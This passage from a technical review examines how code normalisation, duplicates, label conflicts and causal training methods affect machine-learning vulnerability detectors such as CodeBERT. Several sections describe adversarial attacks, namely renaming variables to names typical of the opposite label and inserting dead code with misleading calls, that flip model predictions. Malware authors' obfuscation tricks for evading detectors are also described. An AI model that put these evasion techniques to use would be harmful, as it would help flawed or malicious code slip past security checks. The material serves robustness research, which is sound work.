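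A comparison with simpler models is more convincing. Arp and colleagues trained both a linear classifier on counts of three-token sequences and an automatically assembled ensemble of standard classifiers.

| Detector | Parameters | AUC | Flaws found at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1.2 million | 98.4% | 81.8% |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 98.6% | 96.3% |
| Automatic ensemble | 850,000 | 98.2% | 89.4% |

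At this rate of false alarms, the linear model misses 37 flawed snippets in a thousand and the network misses 182. The linear model adds up weights for windows of three tokens, so it cannot compare the size of an array on one line with the length of a copy four lines later. If the network made such comparisons and they helped, it should have missed fewer. The result shows that a detector can nearly solve this dataset using only three-token windows, though it doesn't prove that the network ignores order.

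Li and colleagues had already found that their buffer detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of the sound snippets in synthetic code but 22.9% of those in a set of 266 snippets from real projects. They attribute the gap to the small number of real snippets in training, but reliance on the templates would also produce it.

### Two buffers that become the same

The next example simplifies the overflow that Warnecke and colleagues analysed.

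```c
char data[50];
char source[100];
memset(source, 'C', 100);
memcpy(data, source, 100);
```

The last line copies 100 bytes into a 50-byte buffer. If the first line read `char data[100];`, the copy would fit and the code would be safe. With numbering that restarts on each line, both versions become this text:

```c
char VAR0[INT0];
char VAR0[INT0];
memset(VAR0, STR0, INT0);
memcpy(VAR0, VAR1, INT0);
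```

The two arrays have the same name even in their declarations, so the text no longer shows which declaration belongs to which `memcpy` argument.

When normalisation gives flawed and unflawed snippets the same text, no training can teach a model to tell them apart. If 30% of the snippets with that text are flawed, the model minimises its loss by giving them all a score of 0.3. In a test set from the same source, about 30% of the snippets with that text are also flawed, and the proportion differs for other texts, so the scores still rank snippets better than chance. The model has learned how often the dataset's makers put a flaw in each template.

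Numbering the values across the whole snippet keeps more information. The table shows the tokens for the size of `data`, the size of `source` and the length of the copy.

| Size of `data` | Numbering restarts on each line | Numbering runs through the snippet | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | `INT0`, `INT0`, `INT0` | `INT0`, `INT1`, `INT1` | yes |
| 100 | `INT0`, `INT0`, `INT0` | `INT0`, `INT0`, `INT0` | no |
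| 200 | `INT0`, `INT0`, `INT0` | `INT0`, `INT1`, `INT1` | no |

The second scheme separates the 50-byte buffer from the 100-byte one, but not from the 200-byte one, because it records whether two numbers are equal but not which is larger. In a test suite where the safe version always has matching sizes, a model could learn that two different numbers mean a flaw. This rule would raise false alarms in real code, where buffers are often larger than the data they hold.

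A normaliser could number the values by size instead, so that the smallest number in a snippet always becomes `INT0`. That would separate all three rows without revealing whether a project tends to use buffers of 1,024. It would still fail where the program computes with the numbers, as in `100 * sizeof(wchar_t)`.

Cutting the snippet to 50 tokens removes more information. In the real sample, the destination buffer is allocated with `new wchar_t[50]`, and all that remains of this line is `INT0 ]` and a semicolon. Even if the original number were kept, the network would receive 50 with no sign that it is the size of `data`. C programmers declare buffers before they use them, so shortening a snippet that ends at the library call removes the declarations first. In the example Arp and colleagues discuss, the cut removes the value of the source string, and therefore its length.

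### What numbered names add

Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues trained detectors on each of their five versions of the same functions. Versions R2 and R4 keep one-digit numbers. The table gives accuracy on functions from GitHub, where guessing scores 50%.

| Version | Random forest | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 52.2% |
| R1 | 61.8% | 65.6% | 51.3% |
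| R2 | 61.1% | 61.4% | 50.9% |
| R3, numbered names | 66.3% | 62.1% | 69.8% |
| R4, numbered names | 65.7% | 63.7% | 50.8% |

Keeping one-digit numbers brought no consistent gain, which is unsurprising because most buffer sizes have more than one digit. The recurrent network's training was probably unstable, because its score fell from 69.8% to 50.8% on R4, which contains everything in R3 and more. The 69.8% is therefore less convincing evidence than it looks for numbered names, which let a model follow a value from line to line.

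The random forest result is more informative because the model reads only weighted token counts, without their order, so it can't follow a value through a function. Numbering the names still raised its accuracy by four to five points. The gain probably comes from placeholders such as `Var9`, which reveal how many variables a function has and how often it uses each. Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues caution against comparing versions directly, because removing conflicting functions left a slightly different dataset for each. With that reservation, the result supports the earlier suspicion about numbered placeholders.

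### Library calls, strings and names as evidence

A library call's name is often the clearest sign of a dangerous operation. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment using only 140 of the 6,045 calls, hand-picked because a commercial tool's rules associate them with buffer and memory-management errors. F1 rose from 85.4% to 92.9%, and the share of flaws found rose from 83.9% to 93.9%. However, restricting the calls also changed the test snippets and raised the share of flawed ones from 29% to 34%, so the comparison isn't clean. But the calls clearly matter to the system. The four flaws it found in released software, which the vendors had fixed without announcement, all involved named calls such as `memcpy`, `memset` and `snprintf`.

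Pipelines that also rename library functions can make safe and unsafe code identical, even if they leave numbers unchanged. Suppose one function contains `free(entry); log_entry(entry);` and another contains the same two calls in the opposite order. The first reads memory after releasing it, a serious flaw, while the second is correct. If the pipeline numbers placeholders in order of appearance, both become `FUN1(VAR1); FUN2(VAR1);`.

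Strings matter most when the task is detecting malicious code. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) studies harmful packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. Such packages often contain the web address or IP address of the attacker's server, or a shell command that gives the attacker control of the machine. Harmless programs also use `os.system`, the function that runs the command. A normaliser that replaces strings turns both a call that clears the screen and a call that gives an attacker control into `os.system(STR)`.

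Attackers also try to hide suspicious strings and names. They encode strings so that an address or command becomes readable only when the program runs, or import `system` under another name. Montaruli and colleagues built edits of this kind and evaded several existing detectors in 87% of attempts. A normaliser for malicious code should undo such edits where it can. It could also replace each string with its kind, such as web address, shell command or ordinary text, which would remove the particular address but keep the reason for suspicion.

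The names that programmers give variables are evidence of what they intended. The function `wmemcpy` copies a given number of wide characters, which take four bytes each on Linux. In the call `wmemcpy(dst, src, n_bytes)`, the name of the last argument suggests that the programmer passed a number of bytes by mistake, in which case the program copies four times as much data as intended. If normalisation turns the call into `wmemcpy(VAR1, VAR2, VAR3)`, readers have no reason to suspect a mistake unless they can also see how the length was calculated.

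### Pre-trained models and unfamiliar text

Early detectors learned everything from the labelled data, so they lost only the information that placeholders replaced. A model pretrained on millions of ordinary functions also loses the use of what it learned there about words such as `len` and `buffer`. For some models, this may be most of the useful knowledge they gained from pretraining. CodeBERT learned from 2.3 million functions in six languages, none of which is C, and descriptive names are among the few things that C code shares with Python or Java.

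It is uncertain how much classifiers are harmed by losing the evidence that normalisation deletes. LineVul and CodeT5+ scored poorly after training on bare tokens, but partly because they could no longer use layout as a shortcut.

Gonçalves, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *SCoPE*, fine-tuned three pre-trained models on functions from CVEfixes, a collection of code from security fixes. They used both the original code and a normalised version with shortened names, simplified strings and no comments. Normalisation barely changed F1, which went from 52% to 51% for CodeBERT and stayed at 49% for CodeGPT and 53% for NatGen. But the two classes were equally large and accuracy was between 49% and 53%, so all three models were guessing even on the original code, and normalisation could hardly have made them worse. It did shorten the average function from 374 tokens to 300, so fewer functions need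 cutting to fit the 512-token limit of two of the models.

Researchers could separate the two effects by pre-training one copy of a model further on normalised code before fine-tuning it. Any remaining gap between that copy and the ordinary model would then come mostly from the missing names.

### Duplicates that leak into the test set

Normalisation also changes what a test measures, because it turns near-duplicates into exact duplicates. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) applied several detectors' preprocessing to the same collections and counted the duplicates before and after.

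| Share of duplicates | Before preprocessing | After the tokenising of Russell and colleagues | After VulDeePecker's slicing and renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal (Chromium and Debian) | 0.6% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| FFmpeg and QEMU | 0.2% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| VulDeePecker's own sources | not given | not given | 67.3% |
| Juliet | not given | 68.6% | not given |

Slicing produces some of the duplicates in the last column, since two starting points can lead to the same statements. The middle column shows the effect of the token scheme alone, which raises the share of duplicates in FFmpeg and QEMU about a hundredfold.

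The duplicate rate for one dataset can vary widely with the pipeline. For Juliet, Brust and colleagues measured 2.6% in their machine-code version when each example came with its context and 9.7% without it, and they cite another study that found 90.2%. They attribute the gap between their rates and the other study's to the nearly identical non-vulnerable functions in each test case, which they removed and the other study kept. Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues found about 35% in the same suite after removing exact copies of the original code.

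How often copies leak from the training set into the test set depends on how many there are. Suppose that a normalised text occurs $k$ times and that each copy goes into the training set with probability $r$. The chance that a given test copy has at least one twin in the training set is

$$1-(1-r)^{k-1}.$$

If 80% of the data is randomly assigned to the training set, a test function whose text occurs twice in the dataset has an 80% chance of having a copy in the training set, and one whose text occurs three times has a 96% chance of having at least one. If a share $d$ of the test functions have a training copy with the same label, and the model has memorised those copies and classifies a share $a$ of the other test functions correctly, its accuracy is $d+(1-d)a$.

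The GitHub results show how much this can matter. Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues removed functions that were identical in the original code but deliberately kept those that became identical only after normalisation, because they considered normalisation part of the classifier. Duplicates made up 26% to 28% of the remaining functions, and one text occurred 77 times. If 27% of the test functions had a duplicate in the training set, a model that memorised those and guessed on the rest would score about 63%, which is within the 61% to 66% range that the random forest and the convolutional network scored.

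Google's AutoML service, which they used as a baseline, doesn't accept duplicates, so for that system alone they also removed duplicates after normalisation. It scored about 51% on R0, R1 and R2, where the random forest scored over 61%. AutoML is a different system, and it reached 62% on R4, so the gap can't be attributed to duplicates alone. Still, the simplest explanation of the scores on the coarser versions is that much of the random forest's apparent skill came from duplicates.

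Recognising a renamed copy of a known flaw is useful, but it doesn't require a neural network. VUDDY, a tool that looks for near-copies of known vulnerable functions, raised no false alarms when Li and colleagues tested it on snippets from real projects, but it missed 95.1% of the flaws. A detector can score well on a test set full of duplicates by recognising copies, so its score doesn't show how well it finds new flaws.

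Duplicates within the test set cause a smaller error. *R+R* (2025), a study of automatic repair, points out that they can move the score either way, because a model's success or failure on one function counts several times.

### Duplicates with opposite labels

When two functions with the same normalised text have different labels, either a label was wrong from the start or normalisation deleted the difference. SCoPE's normalisation helped by exposing a clear case of a wrong label. CVEfixes contains a function `int pos() { return ptr - start; }` and another that differs only in its name, `length`. One is labelled "flawed" and the other "sound". A programmer had apparently renamed the function in a commit that also fixed a flaw elsewhere, and the labelling rule marked the old version as flawed. In all, Gonçalves and colleagues found 905 duplicated entries among 12,035 functions, some with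 conflicting labels.

Even deleting whitespace reveals many such errors. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) deleted only whitespace from pairs of flawed and repaired functions in seven datasets, then removed repeated pairs, pairs whose two versions had become identical, and pairs whose flawed version matched the repaired version in another pair. Of 304,726 pairs, 100,745 remained. Repeated pairs account for 22,767 of those removed, so about 181,000 were removed because the same text appeared as both flawed and repaired code.

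In the example of the two buffers above, by contrast, the labels were right, since one program overflows and the other doesn't, but the normaliser removed the only difference between them. Such collisions are a constant risk because, as *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) notes, a typical security fix changes only a few lines.

Researchers usually treat both cases the same way. Li and colleagues and Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues deleted all snippets with conflicting labels, and Li and colleagues attributed the conflicts partly to errors in the data-flow tool. SCoPE's developers kept one copy, preferring the one labelled "sound". That choice is sensible for `pos` and `length`, but if normalisation caused the conflict, it discards a real flaw and leaves the flaw's normalised text in the dataset labelled "sound".

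Deleting conflicts from the test set makes a detector look better than it is. A classifier of normalised code can only guess on the deleted functions, so the test keeps only the flaws that are still visible after normalisation. In practice a detector must classify such functions too, and has to give the 50-byte and the 100-byte buffer the same answer. Arp and colleagues warn against removing samples with uncertain labels from test data for a similar reason, because the selection uses information that nobody has in practice.

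Researchers can tell the two kinds of conflict apart by applying the pipeline's steps one at a time. If two functions with different labels become identical when the pipeline has only deleted comments, standardised the layout and renamed local variables, they behave the same, and at least one label is wrong unless the flaw depends on the surrounding program. If they become identical only after the pipeline replaces numbers, strings or the names of called functions, both labels may be right. Those functions belong in the test set, and their share directly measures how much evidence the pipeline destroys.

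## Structural inputs and counterfactual training as alternatives

Deleting text removes evidence along with shortcuts, so researchers have looked for ways to weaken only the shortcuts. Some replace the string of characters with a representation of the program's structure. Others keep the input format and change the training, either by limiting how much names can influence a prediction or by adding examples in which a misleading cue no longer predicts the label.

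### Trees, graphs and compiled code

A syntax tree contains no comments or indentation, so a model that reads trees is invariant to reformatting without a separate formatter. It still contains names and literals. Written out in a simple notation, the check in `save_name` becomes

```
(if (greater (name len) (number 64)) (return (minus (number 1))))
```

with `len` and `64` as leaves. A tool can put placeholders on the leaves, but its developer then faces the same choices as with text, including whether to keep `64`.

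A program graph adds edges for control flow and data flow to the syntax tree. *VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) builds such graphs with a tool called Joern and converts the code tokens into vectors, so the network still receives the names, as it does in Devign. The data-flow edges do have an advantage over normalised text, because they show which places hold the same value even without names, whereas a model that reads `VAR2` in two places has to work out the connection.

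Graphs don't hide size either, since a larger function has more nodes. A project's coding habits, such as using `goto` to jump to one cleanup block after every error, also change the graph's shape.

Compiling the code discards more. It removes comments, layout, macros and type aliases such as `u32`, and also local variable names if the developer leaves out debugging information. The compiled `save_name` still compares the length with 64. An optimising compiler goes further than most normalisers, because it also deletes some code that can never run and often gives equivalent loops the same form. But the code must compile, and a single function cut from a version history usually lacks the type definitions it needs. Compiler versions and settings also leave traces, which a classifier can use as a shortcut if the flawed and sound examples come from different builds.

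| Input | What it discards | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised text | comments, layout, the names and literals that the rules cover | token order, size, library calls in most pipelines |
| Syntax tree | comments, layout | names, literals, nesting, size |
| Program graph | comments, layout | the same as the tree, plus explicit control flow and data flow |
| Compiled code without debugging information | comments, layout, macros, type aliases, local names | constants, strings, names of external functions, approximate size |

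Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, measured how much tree and graph networks depend on names by replacing the identifiers in the test code with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The first task in the table is to decide which of 104 programming problems a C program solves, and the second is to find flaws in code from the public Devign dataset.

| Network | Input | Task | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, random names |
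|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBCNN | syntax tree | recognise the problem | 96.8% | 68.5% |
| ASTNN | syntax tree | recognise the problem | 98.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeBERT | text | recognise the problem | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Devign's network | program graph | find flaws | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| CodeBERT | text | find flaws | 63.5% | 57.2% |

Both tree networks' scores fell more than that of CodeBERT, which reads plain text. CodeBERT's pre-training may explain part of the difference, because it had already seen many names in many contexts. The graph network's score on flaws fell less than CodeBERT's, but it started only a few points above the score for always answering "sound", so it had little room to fall.

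### Switching the input after training

*How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, from April 2026, varies the form of the input separately in training and at test time, using either source text or a flattened syntax tree about four times as long. The researchers fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, on C and C++ code from Juliet, with telltale function names and comments removed. They tested the models on a benchmark of 2,740 Java programs, 1,325 of them safe. The table gives the results for Qwen, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two columns before it.

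| Training data | Test input | Safe programs flagged | Flaws found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | text | 76.3% | 83.0% | 53.4% |
| None | trees | 99.9% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 3,100 samples as text | text | 86.6% | 94.8% | 54.1% |
| 3,100 samples as text | trees | 58.3% | 72.3% | 57.0% |
| 3,099 samples as trees | trees | 99.5% | 98.7% | 49.6% |
| 3,099 samples as trees | text | 90.6% | 95.2% | 52.3% |
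| About 70,700 samples as text | text | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |

Training on text made false alarms more common, and training on more text made them universal. Giving the text-trained model trees instead, with no further training, cut false alarms from 86.6% to 58.3%. The researchers conclude that text training teaches the model to treat particular function names, strings and idioms from C as signs of a flaw, so similar code in safe Java programs triggers false alarms. In a tree, the same words appear in longer, more deeply nested text and no longer match the memorised pattern.

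Results for different flaw types partly support this explanation. The largest drop, from 77.1% to 24.4%, was for weak random numbers, where safe and unsafe programs differ in names such as `SecureRandom` and `Random`. For command injection, where an attacker's input reaches a system command, the rate fell only from 99.2% to 88.8%. But both names remain in the tree, and the researchers found that the overlap in vocabulary between languages explains only about 1% of the variation in the drop across flaw types. Switching to trees also made some results worse. The text-trained model flagged 10.0% of the safe programs that use AES/GCM, a strong encryption mode, but 47.5% of the same programs when they were presented as trees, although the string naming the mode was still there.

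The switch raised balanced accuracy by only 2.9 points, because the model flagged fewer flawed programs as well as fewer safe ones. Memorised cues may well be involved, but the results would look similar if the unfamiliar format merely made the model less likely to answer "vulnerable". The pattern recurs on a Python benchmark, where the switch cut false alarms from 85.8% to 55.4% and the share of flaws found from 97.6% to 69.8%. For Llama, however, false alarms on Java fell only from 98.3% to 90.5%.

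Training on trees brought no benefit. The researchers suggest that flattened trees have their own surface cues, which would fit the structural patterns that Germano and colleagues found in Juliet. However, Qwen already flagged 99.9% of the safe trees before training, so the training may instead have failed to teach it anything that carries over to Java.

The researchers propose raising an alarm only when the model flags a program in both formats. This filter would have removed 427 of the 1,147 false alarms on Java. It would also have missed at least 319 more flaws than text input alone, because the model found 319 fewer flaws when given trees.

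### Separating the influence of names

Gao and colleagues try to reduce the misleading influence of names while keeping their useful influence. In their starting example, a network correctly predicts the name of a sorting function as `sort`. When they rename the variable `arr` to `f`, the network predicts `open`, probably because `f` often stands for a file in functions called `open`. Replacing all names with placeholders would prevent this error, but it lowered F1 on the task by 13% for Java and 30% for Python.

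Their method, CREAM, starts from a causal diagram with four parts. $T$ is the names, $F$ is the rest of the code, $K$ is the knowledge that comes from reading both together, and $R$ is the prediction. Influence reaches $R$ by three paths:

- $F\to R$ uses the code without its names, so renaming can't affect it.
- $T\to R$ goes straight from names to the answer, as when `f` suggests `open`.
- $F,T\to K\to R$ uses names in combination with the code around them, as when `len` in a length check helps to explain the check.

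CREAM aims to weaken only the second path. In training, one network processes three versions of each example: the code without names, the names alone, and the whole code. It gives each class a score for each version, $Z_f$, $Z_t$ and $Z_k$. For C, the version without names keeps the names of called functions, so `memcpy` stays. After a first phase that trains the three versions separately, the combined score is their average, and the training loss is

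$$L=L(Z_f,y)+L(Z_t,y)+L(Z_r,y),\qquad Z_r=\tfrac13\,(Z_f+Z_k+Z_t).$$

At prediction, CREAM estimates what the answer would be if the network had only the names. It treats the other two inputs as empty and gives every class the same score $u$ for each, which makes the names-only estimate $\tfrac13(u+u+Z_t)$. CREAM subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of this estimate from $Z_r$. The terms with $u$ are the same for every class and can't change which class wins, so, after multiplying by three, the final score is

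$$Z'=Z_f+Z_k+(1-\alpha)\,Z_t.$$

Suppose that, for some function, the "flawed" score minus the "sound" score is +2.0 for the names alone, −0.5 for the rest of the code, and −0.7 for the whole function. With $\alpha=0$ these differences add up to +0.8, so the classifier labels the function flawed. With $\alpha=0.6$ the names contribute only +0.8, so the total falls to −0.4 and the classifier labels the function sound. Gao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.8 for each dataset.

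The subtraction reduces only what the names contribute by themselves. The network also reads the names when it computes $Z_k$, and the formula does not prevent it from using the same shortcut there. Gao and colleagues' ablation on Devign suggests that the subtraction is not the most important part of the method. The random names are the same kind as before.

| CodeBERT on Devign | Accuracy, original names | Accuracy, random names |
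|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.5% | 57.2% |
| CREAM | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| CREAM without the subtraction | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| CREAM without the loss for names alone | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| CREAM without the loss for code without names | 64.2% | 58.4% |

CREAM gains 4.8 points on renamed code, and 4.1 of those remain without the subtraction. Most of the gain disappears when the network no longer has to classify code without names. CREAM's gain on this task therefore comes largely from also training the network on normalised code. The subtraction matters more for predicting function names, where removing it loses 4.5 of the 12.4 points gained on PHP.

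All of Gao and colleagues' robustness tests change names, including two attacks that search for the most damaging substitutes. The success rate of one of these attacks on Devign fell from 54.0% to 24.6%. A normaliser that covers the same names would cancel such edits completely. On Java function names, CodeBERT with CREAM has an F1 of 47.0 on original code and 36.7 after renaming. If placeholders lowered CodeBERT's score by the 13% mentioned above, it would score about 40 in both cases. CREAM would then be better for ordinary code and normalisation for code with unreliable names. Gao and colleagues give no flaw-detection result for a model trained on placeholders, so the most important comparison here is missing.

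### Names that flip a prediction

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, begin with a short FFmpeg function that allocates memory, tries to initialise it, and frees it if the initialisation reports an error. CodeBERT gave the function a 0.95 probability of being flawed, which matches its label. The researchers then refactored the code without changing its behaviour and renamed the variables `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, and the probability fell to 0.23. They describe the flaw as a memory leak, but the function returns the memory to its caller when the initialisation succeeds, as such functions normally do, so the label may be wrong. Either way, the change in prediction shows that the model depends on names.

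Rahman and colleagues chose new variable names that were frequent in training functions with the opposite label and absent from those with the same label. In a second attack, they inserted a block that never runs but contains calls to library functions typical of the opposite class. The table gives CodeBERT's F1.

| Edit to the test code | Devign | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 36% |
| Random renaming | 61% | 32% |
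| Five most frequent names of the opposite class | 52% | 21% |
| Random code that never runs | 61% | 35% |
| Calls typical of the opposite class, never run | 52% | 10% |

Random renaming did not lower performance on Devign, but carefully chosen names lowered it by nine points. A small drop after normalising the test code is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores names, because placeholders may remove names that favour one prediction without adding names that favour another.

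The researchers' remedy, CausalVul, treats the problem as confounding by hidden factors, possibly the programmer's experience or the type of project. CausalVul computes the existing model's representation $r$ of a function $x$, then picks another training function $x'$ that has the same label and shares names or library calls with $x$. It takes a representation $M_{x'}$ of $x'$ from the model's first four layers and trains a small network to predict the label from $r$ and $M_{x'}$. The early layers supposedly capture surface features, so the network should learn to take shared names from $M_{x'}$ and the reason for the label from $r$.

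At prediction, CausalVul pairs $r$ with 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the results:

$$P(y\mid do(x))\approx\frac1{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}P\big(y\mid r,M_{x'_i}\big).$$

The random partners are unrelated to $x$, so their names should cancel out. The names in $x$ itself are harder to remove, because the model computed $r$ from code that contains them. Training may reduce the network's use of that part of $r$ but is not guaranteed to, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume $r$ contains the causal features. CausalVul can therefore still classify two copies of a function differently when only their names differ, which normalisation would prevent.

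On unedited test code, CausalVul raised CodeBERT's F1 from 61% to between 63% and 66% on Devign, depending on how it chose the second function, and from 38% to 40% or 41% on BigVul. Flagging every function gives about 65% on Devign, so the improvement there means little in practice. Under attack on Devign, the best variants reached 58% with misleading names and 62% with misleading calls, compared with 52% for the ordinary model in both cases. The gains under attack on BigVul were one and three points. The researchers tested each variant on the kind of edit it was built to resist, so these results don't show robustness to other edits. A normaliser would undo the renaming exactly, but most would leave the inserted calls. Deleting library names would also delete `av_malloc` and `av_freep`, which the researchers regard as the real evidence in the FFmpeg example.

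Rahman and colleagues also ran a more independent test, training models on one dataset and evaluating them on the other. Models trained on Devign scored 10% or 11% on BigVul without CausalVul and 11% to 13% with it. Flagging every function would score about 11%. When trained on BigVul and tested on Devign, UniXcoder scored 7% without CausalVul and as much as 21% with it. The paper reports this as a 200% improvement, but 21% is far below the 65% from flagging every Devign function.

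Li and colleagues, who proposed the Cond-Idf measure of project-specific words, also change the training but leave the text as it is. Their method, BPR, trains the model to give similar internal representations to logically related samples, so that it can't simply replace a known shortcut with an unknown one.

### Near-identical functions with opposite labels

A *counterfactual* example is a copy of a function with a small edit that reverses its label. Training on both versions should teach the classifier to rely on the edit, because the two are otherwise identical. Bian and colleagues say that renaming should leave a prediction unchanged, while an effective repair should lower the estimated probability of a flaw. Counterfactual training complements normalisation, which can enforce the first requirement but doesn't help with the second.

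Version histories provide pairs of flawed and repaired functions, and two earlier methods, SVulD and RECON, train models to represent the two versions differently. Bian and colleagues object that neither method requires the model to give the flawed version a higher probability of being flawed, or prevents it from using the change in length that repairs usually cause.

VISION creates its pairs artificially. Egea and colleagues took the 14,473 sound and 471 flawed PrimeVul functions associated with improper input validation and asked GPT-4o-mini to introduce or remove the flaw in each with a minimal change. In one case, it gave a harmless function a new parameter called `user_input` and passed it on unchecked. After discarding failed rewrites, they had 13,778 pairs. They turned the functions into graphs and trained a Devign-based network on different mixtures of originals and rewrites, repeating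 examples to keep the classes balanced. Both versions of a function always went into the same data split, and the test set was the same for every mixture.

| Originals / rewrites in training | Accuracy | Flaws found | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 51.8% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 90% / 10% | 86.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| 60% / 40% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| 50% / 50% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
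| 0% / 100% | 79.9% | 95.7% | 41.5% |

Egea and colleagues take the rise from 51.8% to 97.8% as evidence that the network had stopped using spurious cues. They also divided the test functions into clusters of similar code, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 0.7% to 85.5%. In one function with an unchecked array index, the network trained only on originals was most sensitive to `EPERM`, a standard error code, while the one trained on equal shares responded more to the array and its index.

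The composition of the data allows a simpler explanation. Because sound originals were common, GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 flawed functions, and human programmers wrote 13,349 of the sound ones. A rule that labels every machine-written function as flawed would correctly label 96.9% of the functions and 96.9% of the pairs in the whole collection. No mixture in the table beats that rule on pairs, and the highest accuracy is less than a percentage point above the rule's. The attribution studies in the earlier section on traces of source suggest that a trained classifier could recognise the machine-written code.

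Repeating the rarer kinds of example in training, machine-written sound functions and human-written flawed ones, should weaken this shortcut. But only about 340 different functions of each kind were available, so the network could memorise those and classify the rest by whether a human or a machine wrote them. The last row of the table is the best evidence that it learned more than this, because every function it trained on there was machine-written. Even so, an instruction to add a flaw may leave different traces from an instruction to remove one. The printed rewrites contain comments announcing the new vulnerability. A graph tool may drop the comments, but it keeps the name `user_input`.

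The baseline is also weak, because a network trained only on originals saw the same few hundred flawed functions repeatedly, while one trained with rewrites as well saw thousands of different ones. Some of the improvement may come from the larger number of flawed functions and not from the pairing. A fairer baseline would have been trained on an equal number of flawed functions without matching partners. Another useful control would have GPT-4o-mini rewrite each function without changing its label, so that machine-written code was equally common in both classes. Normalising the names would remove `user_input` but leave the extra parameter.

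The test rewrites used the same language model, prompt and flaw type as the training rewrites, so VISION wasn't tested on a new kind of edit. Human experts did not check whether the 13,349 new flaws are real. Egea and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites may be unrealistic and plan to verify them formally.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models*, present CausalCode, a method that generates examples that break the link between a spurious feature and the label. It then adds a penalty to the training objective that favours representations that stay the same across the altered versions. They applied it to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on four tasks (finding defects, recognising what a program does, translating code and repairing it) and report better robustness to attacks than earlier methods. Covering four tasks is an advantage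 over VISION, which covers a single flaw type. But the penalty can only teach the model to ignore features that the generated examples vary, and Risse and Böhme's experiments give reason to doubt that such robustness extends to other kinds of edits.

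## Tests that separate semantics from a remaining shortcut

Normalisation, data augmentation and CausalCode's penalty all aim for a verdict that stays the same when a function's text changes but its behaviour does not. A useful detector must also change its verdict when an edit adds or removes a flaw. Risse and Böhme state both requirements. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if function $x$ is flawed and 0 if it is sound. Let $t_p$ be an edit that preserves this label and $t_r$ an edit that reverses it. A classifier $c$ should satisfy

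$$c(t_p(x))=c(x)=g(x),\qquad c(t_r(x))=g(t_r(x))=1-g(x).$$

Normalisation guarantees only that $c(t_p(x))=c(x)$ for edits that the normaliser undoes. A detector that always outputs "sound" also meets that condition for every edit.

The table applies four invented detectors to the short `save_name`, whose check lets lengths up to 64 into a 32-byte array.

| Detector | Original | Variables renamed | `64` replaced with `32` | `64` replaced with `48` |
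|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "sound" | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| Flags any call to `memcpy` | flawed | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Flags any function that contains `64` | flawed | flawed | sound | sound |
| Compares the limit with the array size | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed |
| Correct answer | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed |

All four detectors are invariant to renaming. Replacing `64` with `32` repairs the code and exposes the `memcpy` rule, but not the detector that looks for the number 64, which drops its alarm only because that number is gone. Exposing that detector requires an edit that changes the same number but leaves the overflow in place.

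### A score that survives renaming

A recent study of firmware, the software built into devices, shows how easily researchers can read too much into invariance. Rumman, Islam and Rahman (2026), in *Cross-Corpus Evaluation of Generalizable Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, trained language models on firmware code that three experts had checked, and combined five models of 7 billion parameters each. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. With TP and TN for the flawed and sound functions that a model labels correctly, FP for false alarms and FN for missed flaws, it is

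$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The combined models scored 0.73 on the original code, 0.63 after the researchers renamed identifiers, and 0.60 after they changed the compiler or its optimisation settings. The models thus kept 86% and 82% of their original score, which Rumman and colleagues took to show "structural rather than lexical dependence".

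A score that survives renaming doesn't show that a model has learned semantics. The invented 40-line rule has an MCC of 0.50 both before and after renaming. The firmware models could likewise be relying on library calls or the number of local variables, neither of which renaming changes.

The study also found that the models' explanations overlapped with the flawed lines in 78% of correct detections. Counterfactual patching, which tests whether a verdict responds to a repair, confirmed 71% of those cases, so about 55% of correct detections passed both checks. This is better evidence than the renaming test because it tests whether a verdict changes when it should. But the paper doesn't compare the repairs with unrelated edits, which might also have changed some verdicts.

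### Flawed functions and their repairs

In a paired test, a classifier judges both a flawed function and its repaired version. Devign contains no such pairs because its sound functions come from commits that fixed no security flaw. Risse and Böhme therefore built VulnPatchPairs. They copied about 13,100 flawed functions from the public part of Devign and extracted the repaired version of each from the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories. They then trained six language models on Devign or on the pairs and tested each model on both datasets. The table gives their accuracy.

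| Model | Devign to Devign | Devign to pairs | Pairs to pairs | Pairs to Devign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
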